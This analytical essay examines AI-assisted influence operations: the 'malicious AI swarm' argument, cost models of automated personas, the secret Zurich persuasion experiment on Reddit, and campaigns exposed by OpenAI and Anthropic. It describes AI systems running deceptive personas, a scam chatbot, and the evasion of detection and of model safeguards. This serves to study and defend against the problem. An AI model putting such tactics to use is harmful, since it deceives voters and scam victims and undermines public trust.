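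Models may leave traces of their own. Olejnik (2025), in *AI Propaganda factories with language models*, assigned eight political personas, such as an aggressive and sarcastic far-right man or woman, to four models small enough to run on a good home computer. The models replied as these personas to 180 discussions from a Reddit debating forum, and one of the four then graded all 11,520 replies, including its own. Replies typically scored 4.1 to 4.3 out of 5 for matching the assigned style, tone and politics. Scores for sticking to the assigned ideology varied little between topics, with a standard deviation of about 6 per cent of the average for the median persona, though 23 per cent for the least stable.

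Olejnik concludes that such accounts are excessively consistent and that investigators could look for this. But the experiment had no human comparison group, so it can't show that the consistency is excessive. A committed partisan may also sound much the same on every subject, and Olejnik cites earlier work by Kovač and colleagues in which most models expressed their values *less* consistently than people do. The grader was also told which persona to check for, whereas an investigator would have to guess. Consistency is worth testing, but there is no evidence yet that it distinguishes models from people on a real platform.

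A more reliable weakness is that many operators use commercial chatbots, whose owners can read what they type. CNA's *China-linked accounts used ChatGPT to help create fake Facebook personas, avoid detection* reports that in 2026 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT to polish their internal work reports, including one on building Facebook personas. OpenAI could therefore see the plan, while Facebook would see only the personas. OpenAI judged that the operators probably worked for a private company serving Chinese provincial governments. Olejnik points out that operators who run a downloaded model avoid this scrutiny. The public record of AI-assisted operations therefore overrepresents careless operators.

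AI also changes how much deletion matters. People have to run accounts as well as buy them, so add a daily running cost $m$:

$$\text{cost per view} = \frac{c \times p + m}{d}$$

If someone on Musser's middle wage of $5.47 an hour spends six minutes a day on each account, $m$ is 55 cents and a view in the original example costs 3 cents instead of a quarter of a cent. Doubling the deletion rate then raises the cost by only 8 per cent, because wages are most of the cost. If software does the work for a cent a day, a view costs 0.3 cents, and doubling the deletion rate raises that by 83 per cent, because deletion is now the operator's main expense. In this example, automation makes the campaign ten times cheaper, but better enforcement then raises its cost by a larger percentage.

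### Enforcement in 2025 and 2026

The NATO team found that platforms removed an average of 50.4 per cent of the fake accounts within five weeks in 2025, compared with 13 per cent in 2024 and about 20 per cent in 2021. VKontakte's 96 per cent raised the 2025 average, but the other six platforms still removed about 43 per cent on average. Sellers also took longer to deliver, completing 76.5 per cent of orders within three days in 2025, down from about 96 per cent in 2024.

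Deleting an account does not always remove the fake engagement it produced. VKontakte removed 96 per cent of the accounts but left 70 per cent of the fake engagement in place, and on Bluesky all of it remained. When the team reported accounts by hand, no platform removed more than a quarter of them, and X removed 2.5 per cent. X had presumably already deleted the accounts that were easy to detect, so the reported accounts were the ones its systems had missed.

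TikTok appears to be better at removing fake activity that others point out than at finding it through routine searches. It removed only 4 per cent of the NATO team's bots. Democracy Reporting International found 735 TikTok accounts impersonating parties or candidates around five elections in 2024 and 2025, and says the platform took down 78.9 per cent of them after receiving its reports. An account that uses a politician's name is easier to judge than one that sells likes, and a known organisation may get more attention than an ordinary user. TikTok also cleared the fake activity from posts that the NATO researchers showed to its staff, but left it on the others.

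These improvements came while platforms were reducing staff. Myers reports in *Tech giants try to stem flow of US midterm election disinformation unleashed* that Meta and other companies have cut their trust and safety teams under pressure from Republicans and the Trump administration. Automated systems probably account for most of the bulk deletions, so the NATO test is a poor measure of the harm done by the cuts. Staff matter more for detecting a small network of careful personas, which takes an investigator weeks to piece together, and nobody has run a comparable test on such networks.

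The US government has withdrawn further. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI task force on foreign influence operations, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps states protect elections, paused its election work, according to ABC News' *Dismantling of federal efforts to monitor election interference creates opening for foreign*. The Los Angeles Times' *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections lead to midterm* (2025) reports that by November the agency had lost about 1,000 staff and was largely absent from that month's state elections. Federal agencies could quickly establish and announce who was behind a campaign, as they did in October 2024 when they identified a video of ballots being torn up as Russian. Platforms, which removed the accounts themselves, can still detect coordination without that help, though they may find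 it harder to learn who is paying for it.

AI companies have taken on part of the detection work. *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (Bernard, 2026) compares the companies' plans, which also cover directing voters to accurate information. For the elections, Anthropic set up its first "war room", with analysts in three cities, and OpenAI opened an operations centre on 29 October 2026, five days before the vote, where staff examined prompts that its systems had flagged. OpenAI's centre was to stay open until officials had counted all the votes, according to *Election 2026* (Boston 25 News, 2026). An operator who had spent a month preparing personas would have started well before the centre opened, although OpenAI also bans such users at other times of year.

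AI companies can cut off a campaign's access to their models, but they can't delete its accounts on social media platforms. An operator who loses access to ChatGPT can switch to another model the same day and keep every follower. Because AI companies have evidence that the platforms lack, their greatest contribution may be to share it with them.

After the midterms, Saifuddin Ahmed of Nanyang Technological University told CNA that it was "still too early to say" whether the safeguards had worked, and that researchers depend on the platforms for the data. The NATO team finished its purchases and checks in November 2025, a year before the vote.

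## The argument that tireless interactive agents change the costs

Fake accounts cost very little, but somebody has to run them well enough for real people to notice and answer them. Software can now do much of that work at any hour. In January 2026, Schroeder and 21 colleagues argued in *Science* that this makes a new kind of influence operation possible. They worry mainly about large groups of interactive agents, and much less about better posts. These agents are language-model systems that hold conversations, remember them and act on a platform with little human help. A group of them could join a community, stay for months and make one opinion there look popular.

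### How a swarm would work

Schroeder and colleagues call such a group a malicious AI swarm and define it by five features. Its agents keep their identities and memories over time, pursue a shared goal while varying what they say, adapt to people's reactions as they come in, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms. In the port campaign, a swarm might run the retired harbour pilot, the young mother and 300 other personas. The agent playing the pilot would remember that a man it argued with in March has a son who works on the docks, and would ask about the son in April. If jokes about the navy got more replies than warnings about sovereignty, all the personas would start joking, each in its own style, without an employee rewriting their instructions.

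The article names five technical advances that could make this possible:

| Advance | What it could give an operator |
|---|---|
| Coordination without constant central command | One person could run thousands of personas that adapt locally and synchronise with a central program from time to time |
| Mapping of social networks | Agents could find receptive communities and tailor their approach to each one's beliefs |
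| Human-like behaviour | Varied slang, pictures and posting times could get past detectors that look for similar accounts |
| Self-optimisation | Agents could test many versions of a message and spread the ones that do best |
| Constant presence | Personas could stay in a community long enough to change its language and norms |

The components of an AI swarm are better documented than swarms themselves. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory studies in which models changed deep-seated beliefs, the AI-written articles on DC Weekly, and deepfakes (realistic fake video or audio) in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, but none of these was a swarm. They call the harms they expect "conditional claims", which depend on how platforms rank posts, moderate them and earn money. Nine months later, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation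 and Malicious AI Swarms*, still found "no clear evidence" of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale.

Both sides of the dispute cite the Russian Twitter campaign of 2016. Sceptics take its small, partisan audience as a sign that covert campaigns are weak. Schroeder and colleagues take it as a sign of how much a campaign suffers when people do everything by hand. They argue that staff are expensive and slow, and can try only a few ideas. The audience figures don't settle the matter. A tiny share of users saw most of the content, so the agency behind the campaign might have gained a lot from trying more ways to reach everyone else. But it already had hundreds of staff, and it isn't clear that faster experiments would have found a wider audience.

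Self-optimisation also depends on reach. If 1 per cent of readers reply to one version of a post and 1.2 per cent reply to another, an operator needs about 43,000 real views of each version to tell reliably, by the usual statistical standards, which gets more replies. A thousand such tests would take about 85 million views. Schroeder and colleagues imagine millions of tests, though only for a swarm that gets enough feedback. Telling 1 per cent from 3 per cent takes fewer than 800 views of each version, so a campaign with a small audience could quickly drop its worst ideas but couldn't fine-tune its best ones. These tests also measure only replies, which may not show whether a post changes minds.

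### Apparent consensus

The *Science* article's central claim is that people adjust their opinions to what their peers seem to think, often more than to evidence. A swarm could exploit this by making many seemingly unconnected people appear to agree. UBC Science's *AI swarms could hijack democracy* (2026) quotes Schroeder calling the result "the illusion that everyone agrees, engineered at scale".

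Agreement among strangers is informative only if they reached their views independently. Suppose a voter thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the port lease would be bad for her town, which is odds of 1 to 4. Suppose also that a typical local is 1.5 times as likely to oppose the lease if it really is bad. If she hears from $n$ independent opponents, then

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times 1.5^n$$

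Hearing from five opponents raises her estimate to 65 per cent, or odds of about 1.9 to 1. But if one operator controls all five and would have opposed the lease anyway, the posts give her no evidence and her estimate should stay at 20 per cent. None of the posts had to be especially persuasive to mislead her, because her mistake was about how many people were talking.

Real people don't calculate like this, and they may give little weight to strangers online. If the voter suspects that many accounts are fake, each opponent might multiply her odds by only 1.1, and five of them would take her to 29 per cent. Her suspicion would protect her from the swarm, but she would also learn less from her actual neighbours. Schroeder and colleagues count this loss of trust among the harms.

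Simple agents can sometimes create apparent consensus. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Mindless Reply* (2024), Renée DiResta, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, said that the most common AI-run fake account on X was a "reply guy" that just echoed other people's posts. Enough of these accounts can create what she called a "majority illusion". A swarm of sophisticated agents would improve on them mainly by withstanding closer inspection, since a persona that can answer questions about its life is harder to dismiss as a bot.

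The share of a discussion that a swarm can produce depends heavily on the size of the community. Suppose the real members of a port-town forum write 40 comments a week. Ten personas writing four comments each would make up half the discussion. To make up half of a national discussion with 10,000 real comments a week, the operator would need 2,500 personas at the same pace, and each reader would still see only a few of them. A swarm can therefore easily dominate a small group, but it reaches few people there, and in a large group its comments may be too small a share to stand out.

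A small online audience can still matter if it includes influential people. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues use the example of Mali, where an earlier study of a Twitter follower network identified 56,505 Malian accounts. A swarm of 5,000 personas added to those accounts would have made up about 8 per cent of the total. Only 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region used the internet in 2025, so most people there would never encounter the personas directly. But journalists, politicians and religious leaders are more likely to be online, and their posts feed radio shows and word of mouth. A journalist who mistook the swarm for public opinion could pass its message to people without internet access, who would have even less chance of spotting where it came from.

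Schroeder and colleagues also expect swarms to attack journalists, politicians and dissidents with abuse that looks spontaneous and adapts to the victim's replies. By the time investigators work out that the critics are fake, the victim may have left public life.

### The premises and their weak points

The case that agents change an operation's costs rests on four premises:

1. A conversation persuades people more than a broadcast message does.
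2. Operators held few conversations because each one took a person's time.
3. Agents remove that limit.
4. Agents can enter communities where people are already paying attention.
5. So the costs of an influence operation change.

The evidence for the first premise is mixed. Conversations were more persuasive than written messages in the British experiments, but Chen and colleagues found them no more persuasive than campaign advertisements. Even if a reply is no more persuasive than a post, it may be much more likely to be seen. Most posts from an unknown account go unread, but somebody who has just written a comment will probably look at a reply to it.

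The need for labour limited some operators but hardly affected others. Vinci, a former CIA officer, writes in *A spy's guide to fighting AI-driven propaganda and disinformation* that tailoring content to one person's beliefs and desires used to take well-paid teams weeks, and that software does it in seconds. But governments can afford large teams. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes covert operations linked to Chinese law enforcement that seem to have involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. If 300 people each held six conversations an hour for eight hours a day, they would complete the port campaign's 800,000 conversations in 56 days, for about $1.3 million in wages at $10 an hour. A government could afford that but a local party or a small firm could not, so removing the need for labour changes more for smaller operators.

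The third premise was too strong for the models of early 2026. *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, a set of notes on Anthropic's tests of its Claude Mythos Preview model, reports that Anthropic judged the model to need substantial human direction for most steps. It could not manage networks of personas effectively, coordinate the delivery of content or deceive people at scale by itself. Outside evaluators agreed. The version with full safety training refused the tasks from the start, but an operator can download a different model and remove its safeguards.

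Some operators seem to have been using agents to run influence campaigns by September. *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026) cites US officials and security researchers who said that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used Chinese open-source models to run hundreds of agents. The agents opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts. The officials, who spoke anonymously, said agents had handled every stage of the campaigns, which Frenkel and colleagues describe as "crude". This is evidence that software can run a campaign without much supervision, but not that it does so well. Opening accounts and posting are also much easier than keeping up a believable friendship for months.

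Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect people and software to share the work for some time, with people still supplying local knowledge, judgement and accounts that others already trust. They describe four levels of increasing automation. At the first, people use AI to write content, and at the second they direct a set of AI personas. At the third, agents adapt their messages and targets with less supervision. At the fourth, which remains speculative, agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

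This matters most for the fourth premise, because a persona can enter a community without being accepted by it. Models perform much worse in many African languages than in English because there is less data to train them on, and even grammatical text can show ignorance of local politics. The same shortage of data weakens the automated tools that would detect the personas, so speaking one of these languages doesn't reliably protect people. An operator can also ask a local influencer to choose and post what the model writes, but then the influencer solves the distribution problem and the model mostly saves the influencer writing time.

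### Labour costs and recruitment costs

Replacing a paid operator with an agent saves a much larger share of the cost when recruiting listeners is free. If an operator earns $10 an hour and spends ten minutes on each conversation, the labour costs $1.67. An agent costs about 5 cents, roughly what Chen and colleagues paid to run their model. Recruiting the listener through advertisements adds $3.63, the price Chen and colleagues paid. The conversation then costs $5.30 with a person and $3.68 with an agent, a saving of about 31 per cent. If the listener is already in a discussion that the persona can join, recruitment is free and the agent saves about 97 per cent.

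With $h$ for the human's cost, $a$ for the agent's and $r$ for recruitment,

$$\text{share saved} = \frac{h-a}{r+h}$$

The agent saves $1.62 in every case, but that is a smaller share of a larger bill when listeners are expensive to find.

| Cost of finding the listener | Total with a person | Total with an agent | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1.67 | $0.05 | 97% |
| $0.10 | $1.77 | $0.15 | 92% |
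| $0.50 | $2.17 | $0.55 | 75% |
| $1.00 | $2.67 | $1.05 | 61% |
| $3.63 | $5.30 | $3.68 | 31% |
| $10.00 | $11.67 | $10.05 | 14% |

Agents make the most difference when recruiting listeners costs almost nothing. On a budget of $10,000, an operator who advertises for listeners could afford about 1,900 conversations using human staff or 2,700 using agents. An operator who joins existing discussions could afford about 6,000 using staff or 200,000 using agents.

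With free recruitment, an agent's conversation costs 5 cents, the same as one view of a YouTube advertisement at the price Chen and colleagues used. The two were about equally persuasive in surveys, so they would cost about the same per persuaded voter if both lost the same share of that effect in real life.

These savings depend on wages. At the lowest wage in Musser's estimates, $1.41 an hour, ten minutes of work costs about 24 cents. An agent then saves 79 per cent in an existing discussion, but only 5 per cent when the operator has to advertise. Supervision also reduces the saving. If someone paid $10 an hour spends 100 seconds checking the agent's side of each conversation, this adds 28 cents per conversation and cuts the saving in an existing discussion from 97 to 80 per cent.

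To join a discussion, a persona needs an account and a history, and agents make these cheaper too. If each persona took six minutes of work a day, running a thousand of them would cost $365,000 a year with staff paid $10 an hour, but $3,650 with software that cost a cent per persona per day. This difference is the best economic support for the claim about lasting presence. Few clients would pay staff to chat about football for a year before mentioning the port, but an operator could afford to have software do it.

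The number of people available is a harder limit than cost. An operator who can pay for 200,000 conversations still has to find 200,000 people to talk to, and a small country may not have that many people arguing about a port lease online.

### A forum where people ask for arguments

Researchers from the University of Zurich secretly tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly 4 million members, where recruiting participants cost nothing. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it, then give a "delta" to the writer of any reply that makes them reconsider. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), an extended abstract, reports that the researchers used semi-automated accounts to comment on 1,061 posts between November 2024 and March 2025.

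Their software gave each post one of three treatments. Some posts got a reply based only on the post itself. Others got a reply that also used a model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The rest got a reply from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. In each case the software produced 16 drafts, used a second model to pick the best in a knockout tournament and posted the winner, usually after around 15 minutes. A researcher checked every comment.

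| Who wrote the reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI with the poster's inferred details | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI with the post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary human commenters | 3% | 2–3% |

The AI replies did three to six times as well as the average human reply. This comparison favours the AI, because the human average includes remarks written in a few seconds, whereas each AI comment had been chosen over 15 others. But the personalised replies also matched the 98th percentile of the forum's experts, people with at least 30 earlier deltas. Personal details added almost nothing, as in the British experiments. The model trained to sound like the forum did worst, which suggests that fitting in and persuading can require different writing. That model may also have been a weaker system, because the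 other two treatments combined three models.

Over the four months, no user complained that the comments looked like AI, according to the researchers. This is decent evidence for the fourth premise, at least for short exchanges with careful human checks.

The delta rates are much weaker evidence about votes. A delta can mean a small reconsideration, and the researchers didn't follow up to ask whether it had lasted. Some posters might also have given a delta to someone else if the AI hadn't commented, so the rate doesn't measure the AI's persuasive effect. The researchers also dropped 583 posts that had since disappeared from the forum. If posters who didn't want to engage were more likely to delete their posts, the remaining posters would be unusually open to persuasion.

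More importantly, these people had asked for an argument, and the forum's rules require that direct replies challenge the poster. A port-town fishing group has no such rule, and its members might block a stranger who kept correcting them. Even on a forum of millions, the researchers found only about nine suitable posts a day. If the three treatments were about equal in size, their replies earned around 70 deltas on the 478 posts they analysed. The experiment also exposed each poster to one AI voice at a time, so it tested conversation rather than apparent consensus, and it did not measure what other readers of a thread came to believe.

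The forum's members had not consented to the experiment. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. A moderator, Logan MacGregor, told The Washington Post (2025) that he had joined the forum for its civil discussions and felt violated. Reddit announced "formal legal demands" against the researchers. The university's ethics committee had approved the study, and the researchers said the findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation. The moderators feared that publishing the findings would encourage similar experiments, and the team eventually decided not to publish, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

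The invented identities also complicate the evidence, because a poster may have awarded a delta for a trauma counsellor's invented experience. Chen and colleagues found that a fake human identity made no detectable difference, but their fake teacher was arguing about tuition fees, where personal experience may count for less. The team that invented the counsellor never published its full study, so other researchers can't tell whether the arguments or the invented experience persuaded people.

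### Personas for hire

The commercial network that Anthropic exposed in April 2025 sought out discussions on X and Facebook, using more than 100 personas on behalf of clients in several countries. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes how the operator used Claude to write comments and to decide whether each persona should like, share, answer or ignore a particular post. Human operators spend much of their day deciding what deserves a reply, so this automated more of the labour than earlier campaigns had. According to The Hacker News (2025), the personas promoted moderate views that supported or undermined European, Iranian, Emirati and Kenyan interests.

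The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, several hundred per persona. The operator paid nothing for advertising to find these people because, as in the free-recruitment case, they were already on social media. No post went viral, but the operator had chosen to build a long-term presence rather than seek a hit. The network fits the second level of the ladder, and Claude took it partway to the third by making its own decisions about engagement.

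However, "engaged with" is a weak measure because it covers both a like that nobody noticed and a month of friendly messages. Anthropic could see what the operator asked Claude to do, but it has not reported how many people replied, how many trusted the personas or whether anyone changed their mind. The clients evidently thought the service was worth buying, but clients of influence firms often have no better evidence than the firm's own figures.

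GoLaxy, a Chinese company, has described a more ambitious system. According to Defense One (2025), a research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the company in 2010. Goldstein and Benson, two researchers at Vanderbilt University, obtained and published internal company documents. (This is Brett Goldstein, not the lead author of the 2023 forecast.) The Record reports that the 399 pages include photographs of Americans and plans for personas made for a single target. Lawfare summarises the company's "Smart Propaganda System" as software that collects millions of data points a day, builds psychological profiles and generates personas.

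If the system works as described, it would meet several parts of the swarm definition. But the documents are partly sales material. In a passage quoted by Iain Thomson in The Register, GoLaxy claims its system "has already produced certain political effects", but gives no measurement that an outsider could check. Goldstein and Benson say the company has run campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Hong Kong work concerned protests in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence of what today's agents achieve. According to The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy told reporters that it sells business intelligence, has built neither a bot network nor tools to profile individuals, and answers to no government agency. Although the documents are good evidence that somebody wanted to sell such a system, they do little to establish that it changed many minds.

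### A scam that bought its listeners

Criminals had stronger reasons than most propagandists to learn which parts of the work to automate. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on "Operation Date Bait", a romance scam that probably operated from Cambodia and targeted young men in Indonesia. The scammers bought social media advertisements for a fake dating service, targeting men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot that posed as a flirtatious receptionist, asked each man what kind of woman he wanted and sent him to the messaging app Telegram. There, some replies were automated and others came from human staff using ChatGPT. A "mentor" eventually took over and pressed the victim to pay for a series of invented tasks.

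The scammers' messages suggest they were talking to hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not verify either figure. If the figures are roughly right, agents and staff together can keep many deceptive conversations going at once, including some that end in people handing over money.

The scam also supports the sceptics on recruitment. The scammers had a cheap chatbot and still paid to find people for it to talk to, and OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were an important reason people responded. A scam can afford this, but an influence operation may not be able to. At $3.68 per conversation, a scammer who takes $1,000 from each victim covers the cost by catching one person in 272. The port campaign would pay the same price per conversation but earn nothing from a convert, so its client would have to pay the full $74 per persuaded voter.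 Although the scammers had good reason to cut wages, they kept human staff on the later conversations, where a mistake would have cost the most money.

### The missing measurement

No public study has measured how much a swarm changes opinion among a platform's real users. In October 2026, DiResta's *Production, Persuasion, and Power* still treated the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Simulators such as *IO Factory* (2026) let researchers run whole campaigns, but on artificial people instead of voters.

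A convincing field test would place personas in some randomly chosen communities and leave others alone, then survey the members of both. Doing this secretly would repeat the ethical failure of the Reddit experiment on a larger scale. Telling participants which accounts were fake would avoid that problem but remove the effect under study, because apparent consensus works only on people who think the accounts are independent. Researchers could instead recruit volunteers for a purpose-built forum and warn them that some members might be AI, without naming them. This would fairly test people who expect to meet bots, but the results might not apply to a port-town forum, where most members have had no such warning.

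## What exposed campaigns show about reach

Without a field test, researchers know about the reach of AI-assisted operations mostly from exposed campaigns. OpenAI has reported on such campaigns since 2024 and grades many of them on the Breakout Scale. Nimmo, who designed the scale, is now the company's principal investigator.

| Reported | Operation | Category | Where its material got to |
|---|---|---|---|
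| May 2024 | Two Russian operations and one each from China, Iran and Israel | Two or lower | Social media posts and comments with little impact |
| October 2025 | "Nine-emdash Line" (China) | Two | Posts by fake accounts |
| October 2025 | "Stop News" (Russia) | Three in 2024, reassessed in 2025 | Its own YouTube, TikTok and X accounts |
| February 2026 | "Trolling Stone" | Low Four | Mainstream media |
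| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | One | Fake accounts on X |
| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon" (China) | Two | Fake accounts on several platforms |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute (Russia) | Low Three | Posts with few views, and Telegram channels with larger followings |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines" (Iran) | Four for articles, Two for comments | About a dozen online publications |
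| October 2026 | "Dark Clark" (Russia) | Five | News media and politicians in several countries |

CyberScoop reports that OpenAI's June ratings for the two campaigns were a 1 and a 2. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) puts "Tech and Tariffs" in Category One, so the 2 presumably belongs to "Data Center Bandwagon".

The June 2026 campaigns did no better than the five from May 2024, although their operators had two more years of AI progress to draw on. Better models alone therefore may not explain why the highest ratings are the most recent. The two October operations did much better, and the main difference was that they got other people to publish their material.

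### Posting from their own accounts

The five operations of May 2024 used AI mainly to write posts and comments, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). In the Israeli operation, fake accounts posed as Jewish students, African Americans and concerned citizens, praised Israel's military and criticised the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. All five mixed AI text with other material. Nimmo thought at the time that AI did not solve the problem of distribution, Michigan Public (2024) reported.

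The June 2026 campaigns are a fair test of that view because they had fluent text and a subject people cared about. The operators of "Data Center Bandwagon" had ChatGPT write short comments and draw comic strips blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. X accounts posing as Americans posted these next to links to real news stories about power prices. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" requested comments in bulk, along with cartoons of President Trump. Most of the posts OpenAI found got little or no response. X suspended some related accounts that had few or no followers.

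The operators could already produce plenty of text, and they seem to have known that they lacked an audience. One group had ChatGPT polish a report on its Facebook work, which covered groups, hashtags, recommendations and advertising. The group planned to combine ordinary posts with paid advertisements, test topics and formats on different audiences, and keep backup accounts ready. They also tried to reach an existing audience. Posing as Chinese immigrants and other US residents, they had ChatGPT write messages to a YouTuber that encouraged a former Chinese police officer to talk about American policy failures.

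Video did a little better for "Stop News", a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). One of its brands, Newstop Africa, had 172 followers on X, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. Its YouTube and TikTok channels, fronted by an AI newsreader, had about 1,900 followers each. The 50 YouTube videos averaged 5,100 views. On TikTok, the most popular video got 63,300 views, more than 700 times as many as the least popular, which got 87. The operation got something like the rare hit that high volume is supposed to produce, but OpenAI saw no sign that anybody had reshared the videos or that the media had cited them.

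The International Burke Institute relied less on AI and more on other people's reputations. It presented itself as an expert community based in Israel and published an index of national "sovereignty" that was favorable to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of the 36 articles investigators checked on the institute's website were copies of work published elsewhere. The site credited one article on migration to an Australian professor of food science. It also listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama as experts, along with at least three current or former Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) experts who had never heard of the institute, according to CFR's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*. The site was still online when Fortune (2026) reported on OpenAI's findings.

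Users in Russia had ChatGPT write posts advertising the institute's articles, replies to real writers on the newsletter platform Substack, and German-language posts for a Telegram channel. ChatGPT did not write the articles themselves. An operator can copy a Cambridge University Press article, and a model's imitation of one would probably be less impressive. The operators were careless even where a model could have helped. One article called Germany's governing parties "the Svetofor coalition", using a Slavic word for traffic light, and a supposedly American Telegram channel promised "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy".

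Most of the institute's social media posts got few views. About a dozen Telegram channels connected to the operators did better, most with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. Twelve channels of that size would have 120,000 to 240,000 followers in total, but some people may follow several channels and some followers may be fake.

### Articles under invented names

In October 2026 OpenAI looked into the impact of the campaigns that its Russian and Iranian users had mentioned. Campaigns that tried to place stories in established media appeared to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts, according to KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

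The best evidence for this comes from "Bogus Bylines", in which the same Iranian operators used ChatGPT to produce both articles and comments about the conflict between the United States and Iran. They attributed the articles to seven invented journalists, supposedly American or from other Western countries. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or syndicated nearly 100 of the articles. The comments, written in batches in English and Persian, typically drew likes, views and replies in the single or double digits, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. OpenAI put the articles in Category Four and the comments in Category Two, as Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* reports.

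One of the outlets, the London-based Middle East Monitor, has nearly two million Facebook followers and published at least 21 articles by four of the fake authors. Not every follower reads its articles, and an outlet doesn't promote all of them. But if one follower in a hundred saw a link to an article, the link would have reached about 20,000 people, roughly 200 times as many as a comment with just under 100 views. At one follower in a thousand, it would still have reached about 20 times as many.

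The comparison is imperfect because a long article and a short comment do different things, and we don't know how many people finished the articles. The outlets were also mostly small or medium-sized foreign affairs publications, so many of their readers may already have opposed the war. It is still good evidence that an operator with fluent text gets much more exposure by publishing where an audience already exists than by posting from accounts that nobody follows.

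AI also helped the operators place articles. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT is already being weaponized to publish war propaganda in US newsrooms* describes how they gave ChatGPT a draft and a publication's submission rules and asked for suggested edits. Once they were satisfied with the article, they asked ChatGPT to write an email pitching it to the editor. ChatGPT also wrote a biography for one of the personas. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had been more than a shortcut and that it had produced language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which an Iranian operation would have found much harder a few years earlier.

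The pace of publication supports his view. The seven personas published a hundred articles in about 15 months, or roughly one article per persona per month. One competent freelance writer could have produced all of them, so the operators hardly needed AI for volume. They needed quality, meaning English that an editor would accept.

Better quality multiplies with volume when an editor decides who gets an audience:

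$$\text{articles placed} = \text{pitches sent} \times \text{share accepted}$$

Suppose an operator with poor English can send 10 pitches a month and editors accept one in 20. He places six articles a year. If a model lets him send 40 pitches a month and editors accept one in five, he places 96. Either improvement alone would get him only 24. These figures are invented, but they show how an operation could go from occasional success to a steady presence without buying advertisements or followers.

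It is harder to say how much of the result came from AI. Not all of the articles had to persuade an editor. One persona posted in the community section of the progressive American site Daily Kos, where anyone can sign up and staff do not review posts before publication. Another article reached a Florida newspaper, the Port St. Joe Star, through PeaceVoice, a syndication service that the paper had used for years. The article had to satisfy PeaceVoice, but the newspaper's publisher said he had not checked the writer's identity because he trusted the service. Some of the nearly 100 publications were also syndicated copies, so the operators persuaded fewer editors than there were publications.

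Influence operations were placing articles before they had language models, as the Inside Syria Media Center did. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how often editors accepted similar pitches before and after operators started using it. Without those figures, Linvill's judgement is plausible and well informed, but it remains the opinion of one expert.

An influence operation can pay for publication instead of relying on the quality of its writing. In February 2025 OpenAI banned a user, probably in China, who had ChatGPT write long Spanish articles attacking the United States. Mainstream outlets in Latin America published them under the name of an individual and, in some cases, a Chinese company. At least one outlet labelled an article as sponsored content, according to Fox News' *China, Iran-based threat actors have found new ways*. An editor who is paid to run an article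 will probably forgive some clumsy sentences, so sponsored publication is weak evidence that the writing was good.

Outlets can also block this route once they know about it. VOA's *Open AI says Iranian regime used ChatGPT to create fake articles* reports that Middle East Monitor took the articles down and said it was reviewing how it handles submissions. PeaceVoice tightened its rules on AI. But an editor who checks only whether a machine wrote an article will still accept a human-written article from an invented journalist, and may reject an honest contributor who used ChatGPT to correct their English. Calling the author would be more useful, as would checking where the author's social media accounts are based, since at least one persona's accounts showed Iran as their location.

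### How a school event reached a European politician

"Dark Clark" spread further than "Bogus Bylines" but relied less on AI. Its Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. They also used it to forge documents and write scripts for fake audio recordings, but AI-made fakes were a minority of their work.

OpenAI based the highest rating it has given an influence operation on an incident that began in Peru. According to the operators' reports, they used an email address to pose as education officials in Lima and told schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Some Ukrainians admire Bandera, a nationalist leader, for resisting Soviet rule, while many Poles revile him because his movement killed Poles and Jews. Lautman recounts in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin’s Network* that some schools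 complied and sent back photographs. Extra, a Peruvian outlet, reported one event, the Polish press picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning professed Bandera supporters from entering Poland.

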